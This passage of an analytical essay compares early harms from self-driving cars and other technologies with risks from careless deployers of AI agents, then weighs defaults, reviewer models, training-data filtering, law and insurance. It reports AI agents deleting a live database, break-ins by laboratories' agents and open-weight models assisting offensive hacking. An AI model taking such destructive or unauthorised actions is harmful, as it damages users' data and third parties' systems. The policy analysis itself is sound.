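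The previous autumn, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Managers could check video of the operators but rarely did, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video. It named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Uber had moved cars to Arizona in December 2016, after California revoked their registrations because the company had no testing permit.

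Uber's earlier record would have given little warning. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. They had been in 37 crashes and incidents since September 2016, but in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the test car, so an outsider who counted accidents might have blamed other drivers.

After the crash, Uber stopped road tests for nine months. It brought back the second crew member, left Volvo's emergency braking on and installed cameras that alerted supervisors when an operator looked away. In Uber's own simulation, the updated software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg. The company could therefore fix the fault within months once it had a reason to look for it.

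Uber was a large, well-funded company, fringe only in how loosely it supervised its cars, so it resembles OpenAI in 2026 more than a hobbyist. The crash and OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face both happened during testing.

If driver-assistance systems count as self-driving, the first American death came almost two years earlier and had a different culprit. In May 2016, Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla, a car any customer could buy, drove into the side of a truck while running on the company's Autopilot system. Autopilot required him to supervise it.

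### Cruise's accident and Waymo's record

Cruise, owned by General Motors, had the permits that Uber had once lacked. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 mph, according to the suspension order from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2023).

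The next day, Cruise showed officials a video that ended at the first stop, and did not mention the second movement. The officials learned of it from another agency and received the full footage on 13 October. On 24 October they suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for carrying the public, as announced in the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The permits did not prevent the accident, but they let the state take the cars off the road 22 days later.

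Waymo's record is much better. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. That implies about three such crashes instead of 58. Its cars had about 180 crashes that caused any injury, however minor. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

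Outside researchers reached results similar to Waymo's own, which deserve some suspicion because they are a company's account of its own safety. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used federal crash reports up to 2024 and read the descriptions to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary from the insurers' research institute where the three researchers work, reports that the rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. The advantage varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did slightly worse than humans.

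Many of Waymo's crashes seem to result from other people's mistakes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reaches that conclusion from 78 crashes serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo in Tempe, and a second vehicle then hit and killed him and drove away, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). A list of deaths involving Waymo cars would include his, although few people would say Waymo caused it.

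Regulators have still found serious faults. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". Three had driven into an active construction closure, and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The state had already restricted the cars after similar incidents in May. It cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite Waymo's corrections (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). No one was hurt. The same month, federal regulators opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*).

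The freeway ban doesn't contradict Waymo's figures, because both the company and the outside researchers compared its cars with human drivers only on ordinary streets. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, adds that Waymo's software keeps changing, which means older versions drove many of those miles. Even a careful company with a good record in one setting can take the same technology into another where it is less reliable.

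### Whether the market's verdict came in time

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety and commercial success went together in the self-driving car industry. Waymo had a strong safety culture and leads the market. Cruise was more aggressive and had to close, while Uber, whose safety culture was "notoriously lax", had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor leave Tesla's fate open. They believe safety caused the difference, and Cruise's loss of its permit makes this plausible, but four companies are a very small sample. Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, was also rich and patient, which may have helped Waymo both to test slowly and to survive.

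But even if they are right about the cause, the companies withdrew too late to prevent the first death. Uber sold its self-driving unit in December 2020, 33 months after Herzberg died. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, 14 months after the accident in San Francisco.

Companies that expect carelessness to ruin them could become more careful before any verdict. Waymo may well have done so. Uber had the same reasons to be careful in 2017, but it still took the second person out of each car. The date of the first death depends on the company that responds least to the threat of ruin.

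Waymo's record suggests that one lax company, Uber, brought the first serious harm forward by years. Waymo has had three serious crashes in 271 million miles, or one for every 90 million. It had driven about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024, so at that rate we would have expected its first serious crash in 2025, seven years after Herzberg's death. This estimate is crude because it assumes that Waymo's early cars were as safe as its later ones and ignores the years of testing with a human in the driver's seat.

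Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies better to total harm than to the first serious harms. If Uber and Cruise had kept their market share without improving, driverless cars in America would probably be hurting more people now.

### Why these cases are not a sample

Comparing the number of fringe and established cases would mean very little, because people remember these cases for being dramatic. Teoh and colleagues make this point about Uber and Cruise. They write that the two crashes were enough to shut down whole programmes but may not represent how automated vehicles usually crash.

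Established institutions can cause a technology's early harms even when the most famous case involves an outsider or a rogue. Eight years before the Morris worm, a hardware fault in one of the machines running the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, produced corrupted status messages that spread to every other machine and brought down the whole network for about four hours. The network's operators caused that failure, with no outsider involved. Similarly, the first person known to have died in a gene therapy trial, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger, died in 1999 at the University of Pennsylvania, one of the leading centres in the field. The better-known case of the gene-edited babies, which involved a rogue scientist, came later.

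Explosives show the same problem. In 1864, three years before Alfred Nobel patented dynamite, its main ingredient, nitroglycerine, exploded at his family's works in Stockholm and killed his younger brother and several other people. Narayanan and Kapoor mention dynamite as a technology whose use by terrorists led Americans to accept more government surveillance, which makes it sound like a fringe case.

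It is also easy to call those responsible "fringe" after something has gone wrong. In 1988 most people on the internet worked or studied at universities, laboratories and military sites, so the Cornell graduate student who released the Morris worm was a fairly typical user. Uber was one of the most valuable private companies in the world when its test car killed Elaine Herzberg. If Uber had kept a second crew member in the car and that person had spotted her in time, its testing programme might now be seen as bold but sensible.

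Accounts of who caused the Flash Crash changed over time. The regulators' 2010 report described a sale by a large mutual fund company. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with placing huge orders that he meant to cancel, and said he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to market manipulation, though economists dispute how much his orders mattered. A list of harms compiled in 2012 would have put the crash under established firms, but by 2016 it might have been listed under lone traders.

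The larger gap in the evidence is that nobody records the fringe users who did no harm. Amateurs have built radios, rockets and aircraft for a century, mostly without hurting strangers. To know whether fringe users tend to cause the first serious harms, we would need a list of technologies chosen before anyone knew how they turned out, with the number of fringe and typical users for each. No such list seems to exist, so the cases are better evidence of how early harm happens than of how often fringe users cause it.

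### When the fringe came first

Cost best explains who could have caused each harm. In 1816 a steamboat cost far more than an ordinary family could earn in several years, and in 2012 few firms could trade on Knight's scale. By contrast, Morris needed only a university account, Calce needed a home computer, and millions of households could afford the devices behind Mirai. When a technology was expensive, the first accident almost had to happen to an established operator, because hardly anyone else was using it.

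A hobbyist can run an AI agent for the price of a subscription, and copying it costs almost nothing. Only the strongest models resemble the steamboat, because a few laboratories have them before anyone else.

The lack of a licence requirement also mattered, but it was not limited to fringe actors. Shreve needed no permit for his boiler, and West German law did not require Grünenthal to prove that thalidomide was safe. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the drug, and the agency counted 17 affected American children, compared with thousands in West Germany. Several of the 17 were harmed by samples that the company seeking approval had given to doctors while it waited. A licence requirement can therefore prevent most of a harm without preventing the first case. It can also fail to stop someone determined to evade it, like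 He Jiankui.

Anyone can give an agent a password without a licence, so in this respect agents are closer to the internet of 1988 than to medicines or robotaxis. Banks and hospitals, however, must follow the rules of their industries whatever software they use.

Who got hurt depended on how easily the technology could reach strangers. A bursting boiler killed people on or near the boat, and Knight Capital's faulty trading software did most of its damage to the firm itself. The Morris worm and Mirai could reach any vulnerable machine on the network, whoever owned it. An agent with an email account or an open internet connection has similar reach, so a hobbyist's agent could harm people who have never used one.

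Agents meet all three conditions for harms that travel over the internet, so the worm is a reasonable guide to those harms, though not to ones that require privileged access. An agent could repeat Knight's loss only at a firm with similar access to the stock exchanges, which most hobbyists lack.

The cases also suggest that the first serious harms may come from a technology's developers, rather than from fringe or typical users. Gelsinger, Herzberg and thalidomide's first victim all suffered harm from technologies that developers were still testing or had not yet put on sale. None of these developers was a hobbyist, and almost nobody had adopted their technologies. The 2026 break-ins by laboratories' agents resemble these cases more than they resemble the Morris worm.

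## Controls that reach the most permissive deployers

Volvo fitted automatic emergency braking to the car that killed Elaine Herzberg, but Uber had turned it off. Automatic braking protects people even if the driver never reads the manual, but only while it is on. Controls on AI agents have the same weakness, because the most permissive deployers are unlikely to read safety guidance and can often remove controls that slow them down.

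### Safer defaults

Default settings apply even to people who never think about settings. Cursor, the coding tool whose agent deleted PocketOS's database, turns on Auto-review for new users. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that a second, smaller model checks whether the user's request justifies an action before the agent runs it. The reviewer can open files first, since a script may be harmless or disastrous depending on its contents. When it blocks an action, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often find a safer way without asking the user.

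Auto-review blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. People are probably less likely to turn off a control that rarely interrupts them, which matters most for impatient users. But these figures don't measure how many harmful actions get through. Cursor tested the reviewer on 6,122 actions from its own developers' work and on invented emergencies, such as an agent touching production data. Gomes and McPeak don't give an error rate for either test.

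Auto-review might have stopped the PocketOS deletion, because the agent's task didn't call for deleting the live database. But it protects existing users only if they switch it on, and it covers only agents that run locally through Cursor's desktop app.

In the earlier model, 1,000 permissive deployers average one incident a month between them. Suppose a reviewer that is on by default prevents 90% of those incidents. If everyone left it on, the chance of at least one incident in the first month would fall from 63% to about 10%. If one deployer in five turned it off, the chance would be 24%, and those 200 people would cause about 70% of the remaining incidents. Some people override such protections, as the OpenClaw owners did when they bypassed the software's block on insecure connections.

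### What model providers can enforce

A company that hosts a model can refuse a request, close an account or quickly change the model's safeguards. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that some risks, such as agents reproducing sensitive training data, are easier to address in the model than in each product built on it. A provider could also train its model to check with the user before deleting anything, which would protect customers who wouldn't write such a rule themselves.

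Closing accounts works better against criminals than against careless customers. A provider can look for requests to write malware, but Crane's agent was doing ordinary programming for a paying customer. The provider usually can't see whether anyone is supervising the agent, so it may learn of the carelessness only after an accident. It is unclear how often providers close accounts for carelessness alone. A banned customer can also move to another provider or to an open-weight model.

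AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) points out that developers have much less control over an open-weight model after publishing it. Safeguards inside the model may not help much either. British and American government institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that it assisted with offensive hacking without objection, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

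### Screening add-ons

Many owners extend their agents with add-on software written by strangers. A registry that distributes add-ons can scan them for malicious code and hidden instructions, which protects owners who would never inspect the code. It can't protect owners who get their add-ons elsewhere. A legitimate tool for deleting databases will also pass the scan, because deleting databases is its intended function.

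The attack on Cline's users would have been hard to catch this way. The malicious package arrived through an official update and installed OpenClaw, a program many people install on purpose.

Screening at scale also produces false alarms. Suppose that 1% of the 177,436 tools in Stein's study were malicious, and that a scanner caught 95% of those but wrongly flagged 2% of the rest. It would catch nearly 1,700 malicious tools and miss about 90. It would also flag about 3,500 harmless ones, so the registry would need to have people check them or block a lot of useful software. The scan would still be worth doing, but one popular package among the 90 it missed could reach thousands of permissive deployers.

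### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers of open-weight models can try to prevent a dangerous ability from developing, so that the deployer has no setting to switch off. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company found the model getting better at hacking as training continued. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

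Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program's source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
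| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Most of that improvement presumably came from the large increase in late-stage training that Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes.

The British and American institutes judged that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The released K3.1 Pro is much better than K3 at exploiting flaws, so a careless deployer who downloads it still gets a model that is good at hacking.

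Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability, which is more modest than making the model safe. According to Maier, the company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. That rule allows more hacking ability as closed models improve. Moonshot's restraint also has limited effect, because anyone who wants more hacking ability than K3.1 Pro offers can download DeepSeek's model. Neither company can recall copies that people already have.

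The removal may not last, since anyone with the weights can train the model further. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, then tried to teach the models the missing material. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this retraining on 300 million tokens (pieces of words), whereas earlier safeguards could fail within several hundred steps. It did not reduce the models' general ability.

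But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if they were given it, for example through a search tool. This is a serious weakness for agents, because many of them can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering removes precise knowledge but not general tendencies. An agent doesn't need rare knowledge to delete the wrong database, so filtering would do little to prevent accidents like Crane's.

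In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make the removal harder to reverse. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and removed medical documents from the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. In a model of about one billion parameters, restoring the knowledge took 20 times as much retraining as after filtering alone, but that was still only about two million tokens, perhaps as much text as 15 to 20 novels. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, so it may grow with model size, but they didn't test it near the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is nearly 3,000 times as large as their largest model.

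Removing dangerous knowledge from a model may reduce accidental break-ins even if attackers could easily restore it, because careless deployers usually have no reason to do so. The main danger is that a hobbyist downloads a version that somebody else has retrained.

### What the law asks of deployers

In Europe, most of the AI Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or intended for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Permissive deployers therefore face few AI-specific duties until then, and personal use is exempt altogether.

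Under draft guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, and a disclaimer alone is not enough if such uses are foreseeable. A deployer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk legally becomes its provider. A founder who uses a general-purpose agent to select students for a school could therefore become a provider without realising it. But an agent that maintains a car rental database probably falls outside the eight high-risk areas, even if it can delete every booking.

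The Act also regulates the companies that supply the most capable models. Companies that follow a voluntary code of practice assess risks including cyberattack and loss of control, and use measures such as access controls and staged release. These duties may protect a careless deployer's victims more than the deployer's own legal duties do.

Ordinary law also applies. In many countries, victims can sue a deployer for negligence or breach of contract, whatever software caused the damage.

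### When the deployer can't pay

The threat of a lawsuit can influence people who ignore safety guidance, but only if they have something to lose. The economist Steven Shavell calls people "judgment proof" if they can't pay for all the harm they cause. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), he gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm. To that person, the accident is no worse than one that causes $30,000 of harm.

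Suppose a startup with $100,000 in assets holds patient records for several clinics. A leak would cause $5 million in harm. Supervising its AI agent would cost $20,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a leak from 2% to 0.5%.

| Expected yearly cost | Without supervision | With supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from a leak | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| Damages the startup pays | $2,000 | $500 |
| Supervision | $0 | $20,000 |
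| Total for the startup | $2,000 | $20,500 |
| Total for everyone | $100,000 | $45,000 |

Supervision would save $55,000 a year overall, but it would cost the startup an extra $18,500. If the startup must pay for any leak it causes, supervision makes financial sense for it only when its assets exceed about $1.3 million. If it must pay only when it is negligent, supervision also removes the remaining $500 of expected damages, and the threshold falls to $1 million. Shavell likewise found that a negligence rule gives people a stronger incentive to be careful, but not if their assets are low enough.

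Compulsory insurance could change the founder's decision. A fair premium for $5 million of cover would be $100,000 a year without supervision and $25,000 with it. If the insurer can check whether the founder supervises the agent, spending $20,000 on supervision saves $75,000 in premiums. If the insurer can't check, the premium stays the same either way, and insurance leaves the founder even less reason to be careful. Checking would be difficult because a user can switch an agent to auto-approve the day after the policy starts.

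The founder is unlikely to buy this cover voluntarily, since 98% of it would be for damages that the startup could never pay. But making it compulsory can exclude people whose activity is worthwhile but who can't afford the premium, as Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

Insurers were reducing their cover for AI in 2026. In August, Jergler (2026) reported that they appeared to be preparing to exclude it (*Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Lucas (2026) reported that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies (*Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*). Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to help insurers price AI risk, said that most companies had not bought separate AI policies (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies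 Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

Many insurance policies don't mention AI, which can leave insurers and policyholders unsure whether a claim is valid. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a market with no clear standard. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions too. Agents have also made it harder to say what counts as a hack, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). For example, Crane's agent deleted the database with PocketOS's own token, so a policy that covers only intrusions might not have paid.

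An insurance exclusion may make a wealthy firm more careful if the firm notices it, because the firm must then pay for the excluded accidents itself. It makes little difference to a startup that has almost nothing to lose and wouldn't have bought the insurance anyway.

Shavell also considers holding other parties liable if they have assets and can control the risk. For AI agents, these could include the company that makes the tool or hosts the database. A company held liable this way could change its defaults for every customer at once, but it might also raise prices for careful customers or refuse to serve small ones.

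### Restriction or resilience

Society can also protect the likely victims, whoever the deployer is. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call this resilience, meaning a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. As a small example, Railway's disaster backups limited the damage to car rental firms without any change to Crane's agent. A host could go further and keep every deleted database for a few days, which would protect customers even when founders don't know about the PocketOS incident.

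Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience to keeping powerful models from the public, partly because they think restrictions would be hard to enforce. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known. A government serious about restricting strong models would have to limit open-weight releases and even public access to hosted models. One breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat these restrictions, and the damage would be worse if nobody had prepared for it.

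Kapoor and Narayanan also object that restrictions burden companies and legitimate users rather than the people who do harm. The US government once tried to limit encryption because criminals could use it, and encryption later became the basis of online banking. They would rather use AI to find security weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids, and extend payments for reporting flaws beyond technology companies' products.

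Kapoor and Narayanan's essay is mainly about deliberate misuse, but much of the argument also applies to accidents. A hospital that fixes its weak passwords is safer from both criminals and a hobbyist's agent. Resilience does little for records that have already leaked, and it requires many organisations to act. They admit that the US federal government has a poor record of coordinating such work.

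This slowness is the best argument for restricting release while others build defences. Suppose a programme secures 5% of a country's hospitals each month. If a developer holds back a dangerous model for four months, 20% of the hospitals will be secure when permissive deployers get it, and a ten-month delay would raise that to 50%. The delay only postpones the danger if the programme never starts.

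Thompson, to whom Kapoor and Narayanan were replying, also argues for restriction on the grounds that even developers can't foresee what a new model will be able to do. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that limiting access might help in the short run. But they doubt that limiting access can gain more than a few months, since open-weight models follow so closely. They also warn that governments that neglect resilience may later have to impose harsher and less effective restrictions.
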